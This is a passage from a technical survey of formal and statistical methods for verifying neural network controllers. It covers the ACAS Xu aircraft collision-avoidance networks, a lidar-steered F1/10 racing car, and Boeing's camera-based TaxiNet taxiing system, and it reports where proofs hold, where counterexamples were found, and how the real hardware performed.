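A grid of 74.1 million cells covered the whole range of positions and headings. Finding the possible advisories in every cell took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. A program then started with every cell at the maximum value of τ, the time until vertical separation is lost, and followed the aircraft forward one second at a time. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after τ reached zero. Because further steps would give the same set, the proof shows that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart for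 unlimited time.

The program checks the aircraft only once a second, which Clavière and colleagues criticise as not fully sound. In this case the gap between checks is harmless. The aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second and are never more than half a second from a check, so they can't get closer than about 850 feet.

The proof's other restrictions matter more. It assumes that the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate and that the intruder flies straight. Allowing small errors in these turn rates made the proof fail, but with retrained networks that issue advisories more often, it held for errors of 0.2 degrees a second. The method also failed when both aircraft had the same speed, and when the measured position could be wrong by 5%. With that much error, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the analysis had to consider an ownship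 that keeps switching between them until the intruder reaches it.

### Backward from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to verify the original 45 networks over their full range of speeds and distances. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship keeps its speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the sensors are perfect. A real system would face much worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

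Their method replaces analysis of the network with many ordinary runs. It divides positions, headings and speeds into a grid and rounds the state to the middle of its grid cell before passing it to the network, so the network receives only finitely many different inputs. Running the network once per cell shows what it advises anywhere in that cell, and this works for a network of any size or type.

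The search starts from the collisions and works backward:

1. **List every near collision.** Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east. With a coarse grid, four squares of 500 feet cover the ownship's possible positions. There are 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed and 240 of heading, five possible previous advisories, and two cases for altitude (the same throughout, or converging). Multiplied together, this gives 1,267,200 partitions.
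2. **Go back one second.** During a turn at a known rate, the equations of motion are linear, so the program can calculate exactly which states lead into the partition.
3. **Keep only what the networks would do.** For each grid cell among those earlier states, the program runs the networks and checks whether they issue the advisory that leads to the collision. It discards the cells where they don't.
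4. **Repeat.** If no earlier states are left, the partition is safe. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, there is a path from a legitimate start to a near collision.
5. **Replay the path without rounding.** The program simulates the original networks from that start. If the aircraft still come too close, the counterexample is real. If they don't, the program halves one of the grid sizes and searches again.

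Working backward saves a great deal of effort because the program never looks at the many encounters that end safely.

### Collisions in the original system

Bak and Tran tried to prove the system safe over its full operating range, but they usually found a counterexample, confirmed on the original networks, in less than a minute.

The most worrying case is a tail chase. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second, and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second on a slightly different heading. The ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, and by the paper's equations the aircraft would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if the ownship flew straight on. But after seven seconds the system orders a weak right turn, and it then keeps the ownship turning right for most of a minute. The ownship turns almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and after 61 seconds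 the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

Bak and Tran point out that a common way to evaluate these systems can hide such cases. Evaluators simulate many encounters with and without the system and compare how many near collisions occur. A system that prevents hundreds of them scores well even if it also causes a few.

In another counterexample, the system orders a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, and the aircraft still come within 309 feet of each other. The ownship turns right until it is flying in almost the same direction as the intruder, which is eight times as fast and catches it from behind. According to the same equations, a steady weak left turn begun at the same moment would have kept the aircraft about 2,700 feet apart. The system therefore had enough time to avoid the intruder, although the researchers suggest that a longer range might help.

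Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Using a finer grid with 3.7 million partitions, they proved that the system with rounded inputs is safe at these ownship speeds for every intruder speed and direction. The proof took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. This is the widest guarantee anyone had obtained for these networks, but it covers only ownship speeds close to the speed of sound, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast.

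The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,200 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger circle in less than half a second. The gap between checks probably matters little, because the proof covers every starting distance, and an almost identical encounter that began slightly earlier would usually put the aircraft inside the circle at a check. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the time between checks.

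The proof failed for speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and a finer grid led to a real counterexample with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second. The aircraft start at different altitudes and lose vertical separation after 75 seconds, when they are 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet less than the required distance.

The margin is so small that a detail of the set-up could change the result. Katz and colleagues list 40 seconds as one of the nine values of τ for which the networks were trained, while Bak and Tran list 50 instead, and the printed run switches between networks using 50. If 40 is correct, this run used the wrong network for some seconds and would have to be repeated. The tail chase is not affected, because those aircraft are at the same altitude and τ is always zero.

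### What random simulation finds

Before anyone verified the closed loop, researchers had evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran the same number of simulations under their own assumptions, drawing starting states evenly from the whole operating range. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated the full set 100 times for aircraft at the same altitude and 100 times for aircraft at converging altitudes.

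With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million runs contained 17 near collisions on average, or about one in 88,000. At converging altitudes the average was 0.07, because the aircraft also have to meet just as they lose vertical separation. More than nine in ten such batches would contain no failure, and an engineer who ran one of them could easily conclude that the system was safe.

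Simulation also missed the more extreme failures. In 150 million runs with both aircraft at the same altitude, the fastest ownship in a near collision was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882. At converging altitudes, the speeds were 343 and 964 feet per second. The failure rates in simulation show how rare a failure can be among random samples even when a systematic search finds one within a minute. They don't measure the danger in real traffic, where some encounters are far more common than others.

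### What a proof about rounded inputs covers

The original system and the one in the proof differ in a single step. If r(x) is the state x rounded to the middle of its grid cell, then

original: u = N(x)

with rounding: u = N(r(x))

The proof for fast aircraft covers every real position x, but it assumes that the network always receives the rounded position r(x), so that its output is N(r(x)).

Bak and Tran state that a safe verdict for the rounded system doesn't mean the original system, which uses N(x), is safe. If the boundary between "weak left" and "weak right" runs through a grid cell, the original network gives different advice on the two sides, while the network with rounding gives the same advice everywhere in the cell. The original system can therefore follow a sequence of advisories that the proof doesn't cover, and that sequence could end in a collision. A finer grid makes this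 less likely but can't rule it out.

The researchers replay each counterexample on the original networks, so refining the grid can prove that the original system is unsafe, but never that it is safe.

The simplest remedy is for the aircraft's software to round its measurements before it runs the network, so that the proof applies to the software actually in use. Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification, although it usually makes performance slightly worse. Rounding also greatly reduces the computation a proof needs. With the two fixed speeds from the HorizontalCAS study, Bak and Tran verified the larger ACAS Xu networks with rounded inputs in about a minute, although on a large server.

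### Proofs for unlimited time

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that rounding means analysing "only a surrogate system". Their method, VerSAILLE, analyses the original network. It guarantees safety for unlimited time for any network that meets a requirement derived from commands already proved safe.

It uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations. The statement to prove has the form

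start → [(control; motion)*] safe

The star means "repeated any number of times" and the brackets mean "after every possible run". In words, if the system starts in an allowed state, it is safe after any number of rounds of control and motion.

Engineers first prove this statement for a control envelope, a rule that allows a range of commands in each state rather than choosing one. For a car behind another car, the envelope might always allow full braking but allow acceleration only when the gap is large enough. The proof also provides an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves as long as every command obeys the envelope. A program then derives an arithmetic condition on the state and the command from the envelope, and the network has to meet this condition in every state of the invariant.

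For aircraft, the condition contains products and squares of the variables, which ordinary network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool that replaces the curves with straight-line bounds, passes the simpler questions to an existing verifier, and checks each possible counterexample against the exact condition.

They applied it to networks that advise climbing or descending, like those in the VerticalCAS benchmark, and not to the ACAS Xu turn networks. An envelope for vertical manoeuvres already existed. For an intruder in level flight, they analysed eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than clear of conflict. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six failed, and the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each. In one example, the ownship has been told to climb, the network then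 advises a descent, and the aircraft have a near collision six seconds later.

The two successful proofs don't show that the system is safe, even for intruders in level flight. When one of these two networks issues a different advisory, another network takes over, and it may be one of the six that failed. The analysis also leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict". When the intruder could also climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for the two successful networks too.

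### Keeping part of the table

If the lookup table is the authority on what the aircraft should do, engineers can also keep the table's answer wherever the network might differ from it. Damour and colleagues proposed this design, called a safety net, in 2021, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The designers divide the range of states into boxes. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network's advice is consistent with the table. If it can't, the aircraft stores the table's entry for that box. In flight, the software looks for a stored entry first and runs the network only if there is none.

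Damour and colleagues tried this for aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which gave 304,000 boxes. Their two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The stored entries took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, but the networks took up 122 and 218 megabytes.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS with much smaller networks, which reproduce at least 97% of the table. For HorizontalCAS, the turn system, the result is almost a thousand times smaller than the table. They compared the network with the table at every grid point, whereas Damour and colleagues verified whole boxes of states. A check at grid points does not cover the states in between, so the guarantee covers a real flight only if the software rounds its measurements to the grid. The tables for the full aviation standards are up to 10,000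 times larger than the ones in this study.

A safety net makes the system exactly as good as its table. Finding out whether the table keeps aircraft apart would require running the closed-loop analysis on the table instead of the network.

The network may also be unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu turn tables into binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes/no questions that share their common parts. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, with the same advisory in every state. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks. The system needs the advisories' scores to choose a turn when there are several intruders, but the diagrams store only the best advisory, so for now they can replace the tables only in encounters with one intruder.

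## Taking a proof to a physical racing car steered by lidar

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and nobody has reported flying them. In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) set out to verify a controller with at least 21 inputs, then ran it on an F1/10, a physical racing car one-tenth of full size. The car had to drive along a hallway, take a 90-degree right turn and continue along the next hallway without hitting a wall. The network computed the steering angle directly from lidar distance measurements, while the throttle stayed constant.

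Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019) had already computed safe starting positions for a robot that steers by lidar among flat-sided obstacles. Their robot's lidar always pointed the same way, whereas a car's lidar rotates with the car, so each ray sweeps from one wall to another as the car turns.

### The car and the lidar as equations

The plant model is a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one wheel. Its four state variables are the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading θ. With throttle u and steering angle δ, they change as follows:

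- dx/dt = v · cos θ
- dy/dt = v · sin θ
- dv/dt = −1.633 · v + 1.633 · 0.2 · (u − 4)
- dθ/dt = v · tan δ / 0.45

The researchers fitted the constants to the car, except for 0.45, which is the distance in metres between the axles. They fixed u at 16, which gives a top speed of 2.4 metres per second. The network runs ten times a second, so at top speed the car travels 24 centimetres between commands. The full bicycle model includes a slip angle, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. Most verification tools can't handle the arctangent in the formula for this angle, so the researchers set the angle to zero and saw no significant loss of accuracy in the model's predictions.

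The lidar model is harder to analyse. A ray leaves the car at an angle α to its heading, and its length depends on which wall it hits. Where the lidar can reach all four walls around the turn, there are four formulas:

| Direction of the ray | Wall | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| θ + α ≤ θᵣ | Right | dᵣ / cos(90° + θ + α) |
| θᵣ < θ + α ≤ −90° | Bottom | d_b / cos(180° + θ + α) |
| −90° < θ + α ≤ θₗ | Top | dₜ / cos(θ + α) |
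| θₗ < θ + α | Left | dₗ / cos(90° − θ − α) |

Here θᵣ and θₗ are the directions of the turn's two corners, and each d is the shortest distance from the car to the corresponding wall.

The cosine makes the length of some rays very sensitive to the car's heading. Suppose a wall is 0.75 metres away. If a ray that hits it head-on turns by one degree, its length changes by about a tenth of a millimetre. A ray 80 degrees from head-on is 4.3 metres long, and turning it one more degree lengthens it by almost half a metre.

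The choice of formula causes a bigger problem. When a tool follows a set of possible car positions, a ray that points near a corner may hit one wall from some positions and another wall from others, so the tool has to follow both cases. Five such rays can produce up to 32 combinations, and the next measurement can split each one again. A full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. If the direction of a corner is uncertain by one degree, about four of these rays are in doubt. With 21 rays spread over 230 degrees, at most one is.

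### What the tool could prove

The researchers trained networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Both are actor-critic methods, and TD3 is a later version of DDPG that trains two critics to make learning more stable. At each step the car received 10 points minus 0.05δ², where δ is the steering angle in degrees, and it lost 100 points for a crash. The researchers included the steering penalty, which did not apply in turns, to produce smooth controllers that would be easier to verify.

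The researchers used their own tool, Verisig, because they could not encode the lidar model in the other tools. Verisig handles networks with smooth activation functions, such as the tanh used here. It rewrites the network as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden switches, and joins it to the equations for the car and lidar. Another program, Flow\*, then encloses the reachable states with Taylor models.

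The car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to reach the middle of the next hallway. The starting positions covered a band 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the first hallway. The researchers cut this band into slices 0.5 centimetres wide and tried to verify each one separately. If that failed, they used slices of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres.

Ten of the twelve networks with 21 rays passed for the whole band. Verifying a slice took 1.1 to 6.4 hours on average, for a total of 53 to 466 hours of processor time per network. A 41-ray network with two layers of 64 neurons passed on 98 of 100 slices, and the researchers stopped verification of the other two slices after 24 hours. They could not verify a 41-ray network with 128 neurons per layer or either of the 61-ray networks.

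Analysing the network took only 5% to 20% of the time, and the car and lidar equations took the rest. Network size was also a poor predictor of how hard verification would be. All three TD3 networks with 128 neurons per layer passed with the widest slices, while one DDPG network with 64 failed even with the narrowest. For the networks that were hard to verify, small changes in the starting position led to very different simulated runs.

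Each proof covers a single turn. It does not show that the car enters the second hallway in a position and heading from which the same proof would apply to the next turn, so it does not cover a full lap.

### Ten runs per network in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They ran each 21-ray network ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unchanged.

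| Training | Neurons per layer | Verified? (slice width) | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | Yes (0.2 cm) | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | Yes (0.2 cm) | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | Yes (0.2 cm) | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | No | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
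| TD3 | 64 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The ten verified networks completed 90 of 100 runs safely with the surfaces covered and 64 of 100 in the unchanged hallway. One network crashed in all ten of its runs in the unchanged hallway, although the proof had ruled out a crash from any starting position in the band.

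The cause was reflected laser light. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, no light returns to the sensor, and a wall one metre away registers as open space. The lidar formulas don't account for such readings or for any other measurement error. They were otherwise fairly accurate. With the car standing still, more than 90% of the undeflected rays came within 5 centimetres of the predicted length. Some lidar faults remained even with the surfaces covered, and the researchers attribute the crashes in that setup to them.

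The proofs covered a hallway without reflections. Like any such proof, they apply to the vehicle only where the model includes what the vehicle and its sensors do.

The researchers describe verification as "strongly correlated with safe performance" in the covered hallway, but the runs are weak evidence for that. The two networks that could not be verified did just as well there, with 19 safe runs out of 20. In the unchanged hallway, the training algorithm made a larger difference than whether a network had been verified. The TD3 networks completed 50 of 60 runs, and the verified DDPG networks completed 14 of 40.

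The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays at random near the turn. In these simulations, four of the networks were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. The researchers then tried to train a network that could cope with missing rays by varying the starting positions and adding measurement noise, but neither algorithm produced one. A reflection can change a measured distance by several metres, far more than ordinary noise does.

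### Putting the reflections into the model

In 2020 the car was proposed as a shared benchmark, whose simplest version has 21 lidar rays and seven seconds of driving. It is not among the twelve problems in the 2026 competition, and one likely reason is that few tools can express a sensor that switches between formulas. *Verisig 2.0* (2021), an improved version of the original tool, computes tighter sets and was 21 times faster on one benchmark. It also notes that ReachNN\*, a competing tool, cannot handle hybrid models.

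To correct the lidar model, Waite, Robey and colleagues trained a network on 115 of the real runs in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). The network predicts which rays will be reflected, given the car's position and heading. The model then sets those rays to the maximum range and leaves the others unchanged. One controller was safe in 90% of its real runs and in 92% of its simulated runs with this model. Another crashed in every real run but was safe in 29% of simulated runs, which is too optimistic but still a clear warning that the controller was unsafe.

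They also trained a small "denoiser" network to remove the effects of reflections from a scan, and placed it in front of one of the 2020 controllers. Verisig proved that this combination takes the turn safely from the same 20-centimetre band. The proof needed 8,236 slices at about three hours each, or nearly three years of processor time. That is roughly 270 times what the same controller needed without reflections, though the two proofs ran on different machines.

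The proof still covers every starting position in the band, but it now applies to a learned model of reflections in one hallway. Waite and colleagues had too little data to set any aside for testing, and they left a trial on the real car to future work. On some scans, the modelled reflections and the real scan produced steering commands that differed by the full 30-degree range.

### Putting a number on the gap

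Other researchers accept that the model is wrong and try to bound how much the error matters. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, score each run by how far the car violates its required distance from the wall. A negative score means that it kept a margin. They then estimate, with 95% confidence, a score that at least 90% of runs do not exceed. If the real car's path always stays within a distance Δ of the simulated one, then

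risk on the real system ≤ risk in simulation + Δ

They trained six new controllers and simulated each one 50,000 times with each of three lidar models: one with only slight noise, one with five rays missing throughout the run, and one whose readings come from a generative network trained on the real scans. All six had negative scores (a margin) with the first model and positive scores (a violation) with the other two. The controller with the largest margin in the first simulation, 9 centimetres, had the largest violation with the generated scans, 12 centimetres. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls a change in ranking between simulation and the real car a "performance flip" and recommends that researchers report it.

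The bounds held but were too loose to be very useful on their own. For the best controller, the bound allowed a violation of 0.81 metres, compared with 0.05 metres estimated from simulation. The guarantee is statistical, and this test used the simulator with generated scans as the "real system", so the guarantee did not bound the risk on the car itself.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines a statistical bound on the sensing error with an ordinary reachability proof. The bound comes from conformal prediction, which ranks errors by size. If 99 recorded runs and one new run come from the same source, the new run's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. So there is at least a 95% probability that the new run's error is no larger than the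 95th smallest recorded error.

In their version of the racing car, a network and a filter estimate the car's position and heading relative to a planned path from 21 lidar rays. The estimates are worst near the corner, so the researchers divided the hallway into up to nine regions and gave each its own error bound. Verisig then computed every position the car could reach with errors within those bounds. With at least 95% confidence, the car stays more than 20 centimetres from the walls for five seconds, less than the 30 centimetres required in 2020. Up to one run in twenty may break the error bounds. The data came from simulation, and the steering rule is a fixed formula that always turns fully left or fully right.

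Engineers can also bound the gap at each step and design a controller that tolerates it. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple mathematical model f with a detailed simulator f̂ that includes random effects w. They look for a function γ that satisfies

|average of f̂(x, u, w) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state x and command u. The gap can then be large where the model is poor and small elsewhere. To find γ, they run the simulator many times from each of a grid of states, fit a function that covers the measured differences, and add allowances for the states in between and for the limited number of runs.

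The new bound accounts for randomness because an earlier method ignored it. A controller designed with that earlier method steered a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, from the same starting point 1,000 times and hit an obstacle in 44 of those runs. The new bound holds with a stated probability, but it applies to the average next state, so it does not by itself limit how far a single run can stray. It also compares a model with a simulator, so it applies to a real robot only if the simulator is close to reality.

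### Verified controllers on other machines

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) is the most direct successor to the 2020 hardware trials. The study tested neural controllers on a physical cart that balances a pole and on a physical quadrotor. It uses random simulations to establish, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of runs violate a limit or perform worse than a stated level. If a controller fails no run, 459 independent runs are enough. However, the method retrains and retests a controller that fails, so the chance that a bad controller eventually passes is higher than 1% unless later tests are stricter.

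Training starts with a region of states that a conventional linear controller can handle according to a Lyapunov certificate. Each time the network passes the test, the program enlarges the region and trains again. The final region was 6 times as large as the first for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. Both regions grew by an average of about 57% along each axis, but the quadrotor's total growth was larger because it has twelve state variables.

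A network trained with added noise settled the real cart within 1.7 seconds from all three starting distances, while the linear controller took at least 19 seconds. A powerful fan blowing at the cart made little difference to the network. The quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. With the fan on, both final networks completed the course and the linear controller failed. The linear controller was the only one of the three with a mathematical certificate, but the certificate covered a linear model without wind.

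A statistical guarantee has the same weakness. The networks from the first stage of training also passed their test on the smaller region, but both quadrotor versions failed to complete the course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a controller is ready for hardware. This is plausible, since a controller that handles more states can tolerate more model error, but they tested it on only two machines. They also excluded the networks that failed verification from the hardware trials, so the trials cannot show how much better the verified ones were.

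Hardware trials also need many more runs, because ten safe runs with no failures rule out only failure rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. *NeoRacer* (2026) describes a 1:12-scale racing car and a matching simulation model. Every copy of the car has the same hardware and sensors, so different groups could repeat the same trial, pool their logs, and check whether the car stayed within the operating region that a controller's certificate assumes.

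## Verifying an aircraft taxiing controller that sees through a camera

Ivanov and colleagues could describe the racing car's lidar with four formulas because each reading depends only on the car's position, its heading and the nearest wall. Nobody has such formulas for a camera, because a picture of a runway also depends on the sun, clouds, paint and tyre marks, so one position can produce countless images. Without a formula from state to image, a verification tool can't work out which steering commands are possible from a given state.

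Stating the requirement in terms of images instead doesn't help, because it would mean defining every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway, as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The same problem arose with the toy-sized robot car.

Geometry can sometimes supply the missing formula that relates the aircraft's position to the camera image. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) studies an aircraft that lands by camera and uses a geometric camera model to calculate where the runway appears in the image. It attaches this calculation to the controller network, which turns the closed-loop problem into several problems that ordinary network verifiers can solve. But a geometric model leaves out puddles, shadows and anything else that the aircraft's position doesn't determine.

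### Boeing's TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. A 24-layer network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error p (the distance from the centreline in metres) and the heading error θ (the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline in degrees).

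A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle φ. Katz and colleagues use

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft that is 2 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead therefore steers about 1.5 degrees back towards it. The plant is just as simple. The simulated aircraft, a small Cessna, taxis at a constant v = 5 metres per second and has L = 5 metres between its front and back wheels:

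- dp/dt = v · sin θ
- dθ/dt = (v / L) · tan φ

The camera makes this problem hard to verify. If the network received p and θ directly, the problem would be one of the easiest in the yearly competition, because it has two state variables and smooth equations.

Researchers have analysed two very different networks for this task, one from Boeing and one from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020). The second has only 32 ReLU neurons, partly so that verification tools can handle it. All the set-based proofs below concern this smaller network.

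| Analysis | Network | What stands in for the camera | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in simulation | Boeing's | A flight simulator | Concrete failures |
| Probabilistic model | Boeing's | Measured error rates | A probability of failure |
| Run-time monitoring | Boeing's system, with faulty training | Nothing | The aircraft slows or stops |
| Image surrogate | Small | A generative network | A proof for every image it can generate |
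| Local linear models | Small | The same generative network | A proof with most of its checks unfinished |

### Searching for failures in a flight simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested Boeing's network with VerifAI, a toolkit that varies simulation conditions to find runs that break a requirement. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The researchers varied the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The flight simulator X-Plane produced the camera images, and each run lasted 30 seconds.

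Runs could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so the researchers relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there. It did this in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1% of them.

Plotting the results against each condition showed that the network performed poorly in the dim light of early morning. It also steered the aircraft off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. Its poor performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain, because the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations in performance disappeared.

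They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the steering formula had not caused the failures.

The researchers retrained the network several times, each time with as many images as the original training set had:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
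| Random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Much of this gain probably comes from training on the same mix of conditions that the test used. The last network still strayed several metres at the intersection, and it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. In a separate attempt, adding intersection images to an existing training set reduced the success rate from 82% to 73%.

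Like any testing, this search cannot guarantee safety. The percentages also depend on how the researchers weighted the conditions, since they treated every daylight hour as equally likely. But each failure is a complete run that an engineer can replay, and its cause could easily occur at a real airport. The only assumption about images is that the simulator's resemble real ones. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and they note that Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype.

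### Turning error rates into a probability

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace both the camera and Boeing's network with a table of how often the network is wrong. They divide the cross-track error into five bands and the heading into three, then run the network on 11,108 labelled images and count how often it picks each band. For the heading, the counts give these rates:

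| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A simplified controller chooses between going straight, turning left and turning right, and a simplified model of the aircraft's motion determines how it moves from one band to another. Together with the error rates, these form a Markov chain, which moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. PRISM, a model checker for such systems, calculates the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second, regardless of the size of the network.

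The published rates imply a poor system. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline and makes 29 moves, multiplying out the probabilities gives about a 21% chance of leaving the taxiway and about a 25% chance of turning too far. One reason is that the network recognises a right-hand heading only about half the time. Each move is a coarse jump between bands, so these figures are not risks per second or per kilometre.

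Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They used a separate set of images to find patterns of neuron values that had always accompanied large errors. If an image produces one of these patterns, the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The guard rejected 17.9% of the images. With the error rates for the remaining images, the same calculation gives about a 14% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 13% chance of turning too far.

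The rates are only estimates, so the researchers also used the tool FACT to compute confidence intervals for the final probabilities. It could handle only three moves within the two-hour time limit. An aircraft on the centreline takes at least three moves to leave the taxiway, and the chance that it leaves in three is about 0.9% without the guard and 0.4% with it.

The researchers got even these results only by leaving out every type of error that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never mistook the far left of the taxiway for the right-hand side, but with only 398 images from the far left, the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. In the one smaller case where they could include such errors, the intervals hardly changed.

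The more serious assumption is that each image is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so an error on one image doesn't make an error on the next more likely. Fremont and colleagues' results suggest that it does. A shadow or an intersection stays in view for many images in a row, and the network will probably misread most of them. Several errors in a row, which is what it takes to leave the taxiway, are then much more likely than the model predicts. Taking another image also helps less than the model predicts if it contains the same shadow.

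Other studies avoid probabilities and work out how accurate the network has to be. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the rest of the taxiing system and derives conditions on the network's estimates that would keep the whole system safe. Lin and colleagues assume that the estimates of position and heading are never off by more than a fixed amount, and compute the starting states from which the aircraft stays on the runway even with the worst errors that limit allows. Their result holds for any image on which the errors stay within the limit, but an engineer can justify the limit only with data.

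### Monitoring the aircraft while it taxis

If nobody can prove that the network is right about every image, the aircraft can carry equipment that notices when it is wrong. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes such a system, built by Collins Aerospace for the taxiing task. The network steers as long as all goes well, and several conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's position independently:

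- **GPS** provides the preferred estimate, by adding up the measured velocity over time.
- **Conventional computer vision** finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns. The system uses it when GPS is missing or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS position.
- **Inertial sensors** take over if both of the others fail.

Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training images, which helps determine when the system returns to normal operation after an intervention.

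The software selects the estimate with the highest confidence and predicts where the aircraft would come to a stop. It then orders the aircraft to move at normal speed, slow down or stop. Moving slowly shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft doesn't stop on the runway unnecessarily. Engineers used a formal specification to generate the parts that choose between monitors and issue these orders, with a proof that these parts are correct.

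The team tested the system with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened before the aircraft left the safe area. The networks' defects resemble the time-of-day failures that VerifAI found.

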